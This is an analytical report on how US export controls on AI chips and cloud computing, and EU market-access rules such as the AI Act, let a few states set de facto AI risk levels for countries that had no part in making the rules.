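# How export controls and market access set AI risk levels for other countries

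## What it means for one state to set the level of AI risk for others

Suppose a company wants to build an AI data centre in a country that makes no advanced chips. It must import the chips, and a foreign government will license the sale only if the company screens its customers, keeps records of who uses the machines and turns certain users away. The company must accept these terms, which its own government had no part in writing, or do without the chips.

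A few governments can set terms like these for much of the world because they control things that AI developers everywhere need. Some use export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain persons, without a government licence. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Other governments set conditions for selling in their home market. In this report, a rule-making state is one whose domestic rule has effects abroad (the EU counts as one), and an excluded state is one that bears those effects without having helped to make the rule. If the rule makes a disaster more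 or less likely, people in the excluded state live with a level of AI risk that nobody there chose or agreed to, which this report calls their de facto risk level.

### Risk tolerance

Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an authority or company is prepared to accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends expressing it as probability times severity per unit of time, for example less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. A known weakness of this measure is that it treats a 10% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal, at $100 million, though many people would accept the former more readily. Where severity is hard to quantify, the paper instead limits the probability of a specific event, such as a maximum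 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Older industries have numerical risk limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

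AI has nothing comparable. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no developer had stated a risk tolerance in this form; each set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Developers instead publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that these thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and leave out much of what determines its likelihood, such as who is trying to cause it. Developers also judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Total risk can then grow even though each increase looks small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting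 a risk tolerance, and notes that the company will operate with one whether or not it writes it down.

In July 2026, a panel of 40 scientific experts set up by the UN General Assembly similarly found that developers still define their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside verification (United Nations, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026). So when a government makes no rules about AI, its companies decide the level of risk for their customers and for anyone a misused model can reach.

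### Why the risk crosses borders

The clearest channel is the release of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because a decision to release them in one country is in effect a decision for every country. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, alter and run the model, and nobody can recall it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. It also reports that AI systems now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons.

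A model can create risks across borders even if it stays on a company's servers, since a user in one country can rent a model in another to attack a third. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) concluded that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks of AI even within the nation's own territory. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further, calling purely national responses "structurally inadequate".

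The size of the catastrophic risk is still uncertain. When the UN panel's report came out, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). His statement does not establish how likely such harm is. The evidence that these channels exist is much stronger than the evidence for how much danger they transmit.

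The danger also probably differs between countries. The United Nations panel considers poorer countries more exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to absorb and repair the damage. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. The same foreign rule can therefore leave two excluded states with quite different actual levels of risk.

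*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law requires a state to address threats to life that arise on its territory and reach people elsewhere, and that AI development is such a threat. The argument relies on an observation by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about environmental damage, which the paper itself extends to AI. If the argument holds, states that host AI developers owe foreigners some protection, but it does not follow that those states may decide for foreigners how much protection is enough.

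### The four levers and who holds them

A government can impose conditions abroad only if it controls something that people abroad cannot easily replace. At present that means advanced chips, cloud computing, access to the strongest models, or access to a large consumer market.

Chips have a long supply chain in which single companies dominate whole steps. The UN panel names three companies that each have at least 80% of the world market for their step: ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips; and Nvidia in the United States, which designs them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Nvidia a lower share, over 60%, because it measures the share of all the world's AI computing power, including Google's and Amazon's own chips. Three governments can therefore each restrict the supply of chips,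 and American law also covers some chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

A developer without chips can rent computing power, most of which belongs to American companies. According to the research group Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimated that, as of May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Ownership matters separately from location because a government can give orders to a company headquartered in its territory even when the company's machines are abroad.

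The strongest models come almost entirely from companies in the United States and China. The panel's figures for 2025 list 59 notable models from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. A developer can refuse a customer or close an account, and its government can order it to. But the effect may be temporary. If open-weight models trail the leading ones by 3 to 12 months, a country that loses access to a leading model can run a comparable open-weight model within about a year, and no foreign company can take that model away.

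A government that uses access to its consumer market as leverage withholds buyers instead of supplies. The European Union is the main case. It trains few of the leading models, but their makers want European customers, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from them under the AI Act. In Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*, companies describe changing their products to comply, and the outlet suggests that Brussels could shape practice where its law does not directly apply. The office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct, so this wider influence remains a forecast.

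Dependence on foreign AI puts a country at a disadvantage even when no other state exploits it. The United Nations panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing "practical control" over its standards and safeguards. It also says that the ability to withdraw computing support brings "coercive power".

### Level, procedure and access

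Governments can use export controls and market access to make quite different demands, and treating these demands as alike causes much confusion about who sets AI risk for whom.

A rule can set a *level* of risk, as the aviation limit does. For example, it could bar companies from releasing any model that would raise the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe above a stated figure.

A rule may instead prescribe a procedure, such as testing the model, recording the results and reporting serious accidents. A demanding procedure can come close to setting a level of risk without doing so. For example, developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply criteria for acceptable risk, but they decide where to set the threshold. They also add a safety margin for flawed tests, failing safeguards and capabilities that improve after the assessment, as Ziosi and colleagues describe.

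A rule may also govern *access*, meaning who may have the chips, the computing time or the model. The American chip rule of November 2026 is an example. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the rule's purpose is national security, and in particular to prevent buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS does not specify in the announcement how much AI risk would be too much.

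A rule can include a numerical threshold without setting a level of risk. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses one, at 10^25 operations, to identify models for stricter duties. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. A risk threshold specifies how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be, and is the only one of the three that expresses a level of risk. They regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

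Rules on procedure and access can still change the risk indirectly. Campos and colleagues relate the risk that someone will tolerate to the capability at which safeguards become necessary and how well those safeguards must work. Setting any two of these determines the third. A foreign rule that demands certain safeguards for models above a certain capability therefore implies a risk level, even if no official ever calculated it. Calculating it requires modelling each step from capability to harm and estimating its probability. Koessler and colleagues judge such estimates "still highly unreliable", so they advise using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. This difficulty probably helps explain why governments have preferred procedures and access controls, since an official can check whether a report arrived or where a chip went.

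How much such a rule changes the risk depends on how people respond to it. A safety test lowers the risk only if somebody delays or repairs a model because of the result. Access rules might lower the risk or raise it. A customer who cannot get chips may give up a dangerous project, which would lower the risk. But the customer may instead turn to another supplier, or to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and then the risk could stay the same or rise.

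### De facto, negotiated and copied levels

Countries could also limit AI risk by treaty, with governments negotiating the limit and each deciding whether to sign. So far, international talks on AI have produced only statements of intent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the EU announced that they would define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France, and 16 companies promised to set their own, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two years later, the UN panel found that limits still depended on the developers' own thresholds. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that it was too late to ask for a safety pause but that institutions to set safeguards and standards would help. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*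 (Garekar, 2026) reports his plan. Separate UN talks on AI weapons ended that November with no firm commitment except to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Weapons are a harder subject than civilian safety, so that failure is only weak evidence about whether Singapore's plan will succeed.

A country can also choose to copy a foreign standard it approves of. Its parliament enacts its own version of the law and can later amend or repeal it. When another state sets the level of risk de facto, the country has no agreement to sign or law to repeal, and it can avoid that level only by doing without the chips, the model or the customers. Even that sometimes fails, because a country that buys no AI can still be attacked by someone using it.

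These categories overlap in practice. A government may copy a foreign rule mainly because it fears for its chip supply. A negotiated limit is negotiated only for the governments that take part in the talks. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. If the governments at Seoul had agreed on a numerical limit, it would have been a de facto level for most of the world.

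Any rule of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it changes the risk that people in excluded states live with, and in which direction. The second is what right one state has to make that decision for another, since one of the oldest tests of an acceptable risk, which Koessler and colleagues also list, is whether the people who bear it have agreed to it.

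## Theories of why rules spread beyond the state that makes them

A law normally binds only people and companies within reach of the state that passed it, but scholars have described two ways it can spread to an excluded state. A company may find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than different rules in different places. Or a government may control something that foreigners cannot do without, and refuse it to anyone who rejects its terms. Both theories are older than current AI rules, and they differ on which rules spread and how long the influence lasts.

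### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It happens de facto when companies follow the rules everywhere, and de jure when other states copy them into their own law. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) places the effect somewhere between cooperation and coercion. Foreign governments don't sign an agreement, and the EU doesn't threaten them. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules for what it sells them. If making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it sells the European version to everyone. Many of these companies would have preferred a laxer rule.

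Bradford sets out five conditions for EU rules to spread abroad. Four explain why a foreign company follows those rules in Europe: the size of the EU market, the EU's capacity to regulate, strict standards, and regulatory targets that cannot move away. The fifth, that it is hard to make different versions of the product for different markets, explains why the company then applies the rules elsewhere.

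A market's influence on a company depends on how large it is relative to the company's other sales and on how easily the company could sell elsewhere. The EU's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold many there, adapted.

A large market gives a government little influence unless the government also has regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them, if necessary by shutting those companies out of the market. Bradford thought in 2014 that few governments besides the EU and the United States had this capacity. The EU lacks it in fields such as security policy, where its member states have kept most of the power.

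The standards must also be strict, because a company that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the laxer ones too. Bradford traces the EU's strictness partly to its precautionary principle, which lets regulators act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone has quantified the risk. American agencies generally have to quantify a risk first and show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs. If two jurisdictions are each stricter on different points, a company with a single product must satisfy both, and its customers everywhere get a product that meets stricter rules than either government required. A government that prefers a laxer rule cannot use it to displace the EU standard, because only a stricter rule would do that. To the extent that strict rules reduce risk, the Brussels effect can therefore give a country less AI risk than its own government would have accepted, but not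 more.

The fourth condition is that what the EU regulates cannot move elsewhere. People who buy food or toys in Europe stay there whatever the rules are, but a European tax on financial transactions could drive trading abroad. Similarly, chatbot users will not emigrate to escape a safety rule, but a research laboratory might. Rules about AI sold to Europeans should therefore spread to other countries more readily than rules about AI developed in Europe.

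Finally, the product must be hard to split by market. The obstacle may be legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, although the American authorities had cleared it. The companies could not merge in one part of the world and stay separate in another, so the EU's decision ended the deal worldwide. The obstacle may also be technical, as when Google found it difficult to isolate the data it collected in Europe, or it may be cost. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the goods. But film distributors split their market easily by giving DVDs regional codes, and an employer can pay different wages in every country. In such cases the EU gets compliance only in Europe.

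The de jure effect may follow, because an exporter that has already paid to meet the EU standard has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rule, so that domestic rivals bear the cost too.

### The company's choice as an inequality

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turned the last condition into a calculation. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU at all. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, enough to keep most large companies there. The company then chooses between one version and two. In simplified form, it applies the strict version everywhere if

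*S* > *n* × *c* + *L*

where *S* is the cost of running a separate version for the rest of the world, *n* is the number of users outside the EU, *c* is the cost of compliance for each of them, and *L* is the revenue lost if those users like the strict version less. The fixed cost of compliance, such as designing a new test, does not appear, because the company has already paid it in order to sell in Europe.

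Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company has 300 million users outside the EU who like the strict and separate versions of its product equally, so *L* is zero. Applying the EU rule to these users would cost €0.10 each, or €30 million in all. If a separate version for them would cost €50 million, the company saves €20 million by giving everyone the strict one. If it would cost only €10 million, the company saves €20 million by offering both versions, and users outside the EU don't get the strict one.

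The result can change even if the rule doesn't. If the company's users outside the EU doubled to 600 million, extending compliance to them would cost €60 million, and even the €50 million separate version would be cheaper. The separate version would also be cheaper with 300 million users if the strict version were slower and lost the company €40 million in sales. *L* can also be negative. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers may take compliance as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the EU's safety mark, and may pay more for it.

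The cost of making a separate version of an AI system depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to split. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". A developer collects data, trains a model on it, adjusts the trained model and then builds an interface. A rule about the training data may force the developer to train a second model from the beginning. A rule that users must know they are talking to a machine requires only a line of text, which the developer can show only to Europeans. Tesla also split its product late. It used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe, to satisfy European rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

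The same reasoning suggests which safety measures would reach excluded states. A developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, however many people later use it, so the cost per user is close to zero and the results are available for every market. If the developer then retrains the model to remove a danger, everyone probably gets the safer model. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is easier to switch off country by country. Human review is expensive to extend because more users require more reviewers. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to one 2021 report. A company can also launch late in Europe, or not at all, and then the rest of the world gets the product without the European safeguards.

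### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung used this framework to predict the effect of the EU's AI Act from the European Commission's April 2021 draft. They expected some of the Act's rules to spread beyond the EU.

| Part of the draft | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Would other states copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Perhaps, if it covered recommendation algorithms and forced basic changes to them | Unclear |
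| Bans on social scoring and on live biometric identification by police | Probably not, since they mainly bind governments | Unclear |
| High-risk: products already under safety law, such as medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely, where the requirements are new | Possible |
| High-risk: hiring, firing and allocating work | Plausible, if buyers see compliance as a benefit | Possible |
| High-risk: remote biometric identification; also legal software | Perhaps, if the EU's requirements become the accepted standard | Possible |
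| High-risk: policing, education, credit scoring, infrastructure | Probably not, since these markets are regional | Possible |
| General-purpose models that others could put to high-risk uses | Likely for some, depending on the final law and on whether compliance affects training | Possible |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Likely for some, if customers value being told | Unclear, and California had legislated first |

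They thought the duties on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems were reasonably likely to spread. The data rules might or might not. Offering a separate version for Europe would mean splitting development early, which favours a single version. But if regulators read the rules as requiring European training data, companies would have to build separate versions anyway.

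They suggested that the Act's most important effect might be de jure, with other states copying its requirements for high-risk systems. They thought this more likely in China, which had often borrowed from EU law, than at the US federal level. But they found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, where anyone had shown that companies complying abroad led a foreign government to copy it. This is weak evidence for the lobbying mechanism Bradford describes.

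When the forecast was made, the draft did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, and EU institutions were still arguing over whether to regulate them. Legislators added separate rules for these models only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The forecast was therefore most conditional for the models that matter most for catastrophic risk.

### The case that nobody sets the rule

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), written after the Act became law, is more sceptical. It argues that experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, better describes the Act's influence. In this theory, several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ, but no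 government sets the rules for the rest.

Crum's argument about the market concerns Bradford's last condition. Internet platforms are hard to split because their value lies in connecting users to one another. AI applications work more like plug-ins. A customer can replace one model with another, and a supplier can adapt its product for each country, especially when the AI is built into a car or a medical device. Some of the biggest customers are governments, which can specify what they want.

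Crum also argues that the Act is a poor template. It mostly prescribes procedures and leaves companies considerable freedom as long as they document and justify their choices. Standards bodies, companies and outside experts fill in the details later, drawing on experience from other countries. The Act also contains two strategies, with national authorities supervising high-risk applications and a central office in Brussels supervising general-purpose models. He expects other states to copy the outright bans more readily than the rest of the Act, because the bans are clear.

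This argument is stronger for governments than for the companies that train the largest models. Most of Crum's examples of divisible products are applications, but the expensive part of a general-purpose model is the training, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected splitting to cost the most. Vague procedures are hard for a parliament to copy, but a company that has set up a testing procedure for Europe can easily use the results elsewhere. Crum's point about plug-ins still matters, because if a strict model is worse at something customers want, those outside the EU can switch to a competitor's, which raises *L*.

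Crum presents the two theories as points on a spectrum, and his article as an assessment made before the Act's effects could be measured. If he is right, each government keeps its own risk tolerance and learns from the others how to apply it. That describes governments whose regulators can run such experiments, but a country with no AI regulator and no leading developer has little to contribute, and its people would still live with whatever safeguards foreign companies chose to include.

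### Weaponized interdependence

The Brussels effect concerns access to buyers. The usual explanation for control over supplies comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019). Economic networks often grow unevenly because newcomers connect where most others are already connected, so a few hubs end up handling much of the traffic. Many people had expected globalization to scatter power among countries instead. Farrell and Newman note that private companies often build these hubs because centralizing makes a complicated system easier to manage. A government with authority over a hub can later use it for its own purposes.

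Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use a network hub. The panopticon effect is the ability to learn what others are doing by reading the traffic that passes through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off. To use either, a government needs effective jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions and norms at home. A state can make little use of a hub on its own soil if its law gives no agency the power to inspect or block the traffic.

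Farrell and Newman tested their theory on the internet and on SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment messages. They chose these cases because American jurisdiction and institutions differed between them, and both fitted the theory. Two cases make the theory plausible but don't show how often such power works. The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage over others". On this view, cutting someone off is only one option, and a government may gain more by threatening to do so and offering access in return for a change in policy.

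Advanced chips fit the theory well. The United States has authority even over some of the supply chain's foreign hubs, because its foreign direct product rule extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It also has an agency, BIS, that can grant and refuse licences. Refusing a licence uses the chokepoint. Granting one on condition that the buyer records who uses the machines also provides some of the surveillance that the theory calls the panopticon.

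The theory fits chips imperfectly because it is about flows of money and information. SWIFT can cut off a bank immediately, but chips keep working after delivery, so a ban stops a country from expanding or replacing its computing power but leaves what it already has. Cloud computing is closer to the original cases because the provider can see who its customers are and end their access at any time.

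### Denial and cost

Export controls and the Brussels effect put pressure on companies in different ways. A developer that rejects an EU rule loses its European customers but keeps all the others. If it accepts the rule, it can still choose whether to apply it in Brazil or Kenya, and that choice depends on its own costs. A data centre that rejects the conditions of an American chip licence does not get the chips, so the pressure on it doesn't depend on whether two versions of a product would be cheaper than one.

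The Brussels effect fails when a company splits its market, because only Europeans then get the strict version. Export controls depend on a split market, because the government allows sales to some buyers and refuses them to others. If sellers could not tell customers apart, the government could only allow the sale to everybody or forbid it to everybody. Export controls deliberately give countries different access, whereas the Brussels effect tends to give them all the same safeguards.

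A chip buyer compares what it would earn under the licence conditions with what it would earn using other chips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data centre would earn €100 million a year with American chips and €60 million with the best alternative. It would accept licence conditions that cost it up to €40 million a year. The American government could use those conditions to require safety measures or something unrelated to safety.

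### What happens when substitutes appear

If the alternative chips improved until the data centre could earn €90 million with them, it would accept conditions costing no more than €10 million. If the conditions cost more, it would change supplier and no longer be bound by any of them, including any that made AI safer. Restricting access to chips may also shorten the time that a state can use access to impose conditions, since a country that has lost access, or fears losing it, has a reason to pay for alternatives even when they are worse. Farrell and Newman warn of overuse partly because targeted states may respond this way. Their account of networks also explains why substitutes may come slowly, since a new supplier has to attract customers away from a hub that is useful because everyone already uses it.

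The Brussels effect should weaken more gradually. Bradford expected growing demand in places like China to make companies less dependent on European buyers, and new technology to make products easier to split into regional versions. Companies would stop applying EU rules elsewhere at different times, each when a separate version became cheaper than extending compliance. They would normally still follow the rules in Europe, so only people elsewhere would lose the protection. Competing products can also weaken the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected little substitution inside the EU, where every seller must follow the same rules, and much more outside it, where compliant systems compete with systems that never had to comply.

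Bradford believed that regulatory power would outlast sanctions because countries under embargo could increasingly find other suppliers. Farrell and Newman's theory implies that an embargo is much harder to escape when the embargoed good passes through a single hub. Chips are a test of this disagreement, and the outcome depends on how good the alternatives to American chips become.

Experimentalist governance makes a third prediction. If governments copy a rule because it works, they have no reason to drop it when they find a new chip supplier or market. If they kept a safety rule after the rule-making state lost its leverage, that would be good evidence for Crum's view.

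### What theory alone cannot show

A company's behaviour rarely reveals its reasons. A developer that tests every model before releasing it anywhere may be extending its EU compliance to other markets, but it may also be following a Californian law, protecting its reputation or doing what it had planned anyway. The cost figures that would settle the question are mostly private. Similarly, Siegmann and Anderljung point out that two states may pass similar laws because they face the same problem, so a resemblance does not show that one influenced the other. To show influence, a researcher would have to trace how it travelled, for example through officials who cited the foreign law when drafting their own.

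The theories also explain how rules spread but don't show whether the rules are good. Bradford deliberately leaves that question open. She writes that the Brussels effect makes regulation too strict if other countries' rules were already right, but may improve those rules if they were too weak. No one can tell which is true of AI without knowing how much risk the rules remove. Export controls pose a further problem because a government can use a chokepoint for any purpose. Whether American and European rules even aim to limit AI risk depends on what they require.

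## What American export rules on chips and cloud computing require abroad

American export law deals with AI mainly through hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the aim was to stop certain foreign military and intelligence services from using the chips to develop weapons, plan operations and monitor citizens. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries. Since November 2026, BIS has also used the controls to restrict whom a foreign data centre may serve.

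A sale that requires a licence can still go ahead if BIS approves it. The seller applies to BIS, which follows a review policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and case-by-case review has no default. Two countries under the same licence requirement can therefore have very different access to chips.

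### How American law follows a chip abroad

The regulations cover exports from the United States to another country, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change a product's user or use within a single foreign country. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need permission from the US government to sell its chips to another company in Malaysia.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many reach their buyers without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to these chips if they meet two tests. First, the manufacturer must have used certain American technology or software directly, or a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. Second, the chip must be going to a destination or recipient covered by the rule. The regulations then apply much as if an American factory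 had made the chip.

Suppose a company in Singapore designs an AI chip with American software, has it made in Taiwan on American machines and sells it to a buyer in Brazil. None of these companies is American and the chip never enters the United States. If the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list, the seller still needs an American licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish a foreign company that sells without one by adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people whose suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods.

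BIS has extended these rules several times. In December 2024 it applied them to more foreign-made goods and added list entries for advanced memory and chipmaking equipment (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). When BIS repealed other rules in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

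A chip can be subject to American law anywhere in the world without needing a licence. A French company buying chips for French customers, for example, currently needs none. Because American law already covers those chips, the American government could require a licence by adding France to a list. The November 2026 rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add any country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

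Ownership can also trigger a licence requirement. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. (This section calls such a company Chinese if the headquarters is in China.) The requirement applies wherever the company receives the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that the requirement was still in force. Its status was in doubt because BIS had moved it into a part of the regulations changed by the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing.

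### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country, with exceptions for sales that BIS considered low-risk. It would also have required a licence, for the first time, to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS planned to judge applications by the destination, the amount of computing power or the model's performance, and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

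The rule divided the world into three tiers. The first was a small group of close allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, whose companies could buy chips fairly freely. For some purchases, the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the promise also covered renting out access to the chips through the cloud.

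For very large orders, the seller had to give BIS the buyer's promise before the first shipment. BIS measured orders by the combined total processing performance (TPP) of their chips. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold for prior notice was 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

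China and the other arms-embargoed countries were in another tier, for which BIS would presume refusal of a licence for any quantity of chips. The remaining countries were in between. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, by the investment writer Gayed (2026), counts more than 120 of them. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that BIS would presume approval until the chips sent to one of these countries reached a set allocation, and refuse further licences after that. A company's chance of getting a licence could therefore depend on how many chips other companies in its country had already bought.

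BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a programme to approve foreign data centres in advance if they met security conditions, so that they could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule built on this programme and limited how much computing power approved companies could install in different parts of the world.

The control on model weights addressed a different danger, that a thief could copy a model's weights and get the result of the training without needing the chips. BIS therefore wanted strict security wherever the most advanced American models were stored abroad. It also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, which would have extended American control to some models trained outside the United States. The control did not apply to open-weight models.

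BIS justified the rule partly by the dangers of AI itself. It warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also quoted a presidential memorandum saying that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections. The rule's main tests for a licence concerned who would hold the chips or weights, how well the holder would guard them and how much computing power was involved. These tests did not address unintended harm, so a developer could have used a secure data centre in a trusted country to train a model that nobody had tested for safety.

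The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the government had developed the rule without formally consulting the industry. It also rejected BIS's statement that the rule would address "only the starkest risks" and leave most AI technology alone. SIA's opposition is unsurprising because its members stood to lose sales, but a licence requirement for every country clearly affected far more buyers than those BIS suspected of dangerous plans.

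Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The country allocations and the control on weights therefore never took effect. The rule shows what one American administration was prepared to impose on other countries, but there is no enforcement record to show whether it would have reduced risk.

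### The five countries and the American exception

The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued the rule but says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a presidential order adopted that name, but the controls cover ordinary AI chips and are not limited to systems that surpass humans.

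The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers of chips within those countries. BIS requires the licences because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries, meaning that chips may end up with buyers who could not lawfully have received them directly. The rule also describes this risk as "unacceptable", which is a statement of tolerance for diversion risk, but BIS gives no figure for how much diversion it would accept. The rule also does not set out the evidence for each country, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. A government that wanted its country taken off the list would not know what to improve.

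The exception for American companies also covers foreign companies with an American ultimate parent. It applies only if the seller reports the transactions, and Gayed gives 1 December 2026 as the start of the first monthly reporting cycle. Under the exception, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips.

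There is a plausible security reason for treating the two companies differently. American authorities can demand records from an American parent company and prosecute it more easily than they can a foreign one. But the exception also gives American companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets, which Gayed emphasises to investors. The exception does not depend on what either company does with the chips, so if both trained the same dangerous model, only the Malaysian company would have needed permission to get the hardware.

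### The control on data centres

Another part of the rule applies to data centres in any foreign country. Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could often rent them abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the results of a calculation but no controlled product.

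The new rule narrows this gap without treating every cloud service as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or any of the more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Iran and North Korea. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in those countries. Selling chips to a data centre in France can therefore require a licence if the data centre serves a Chinese company.

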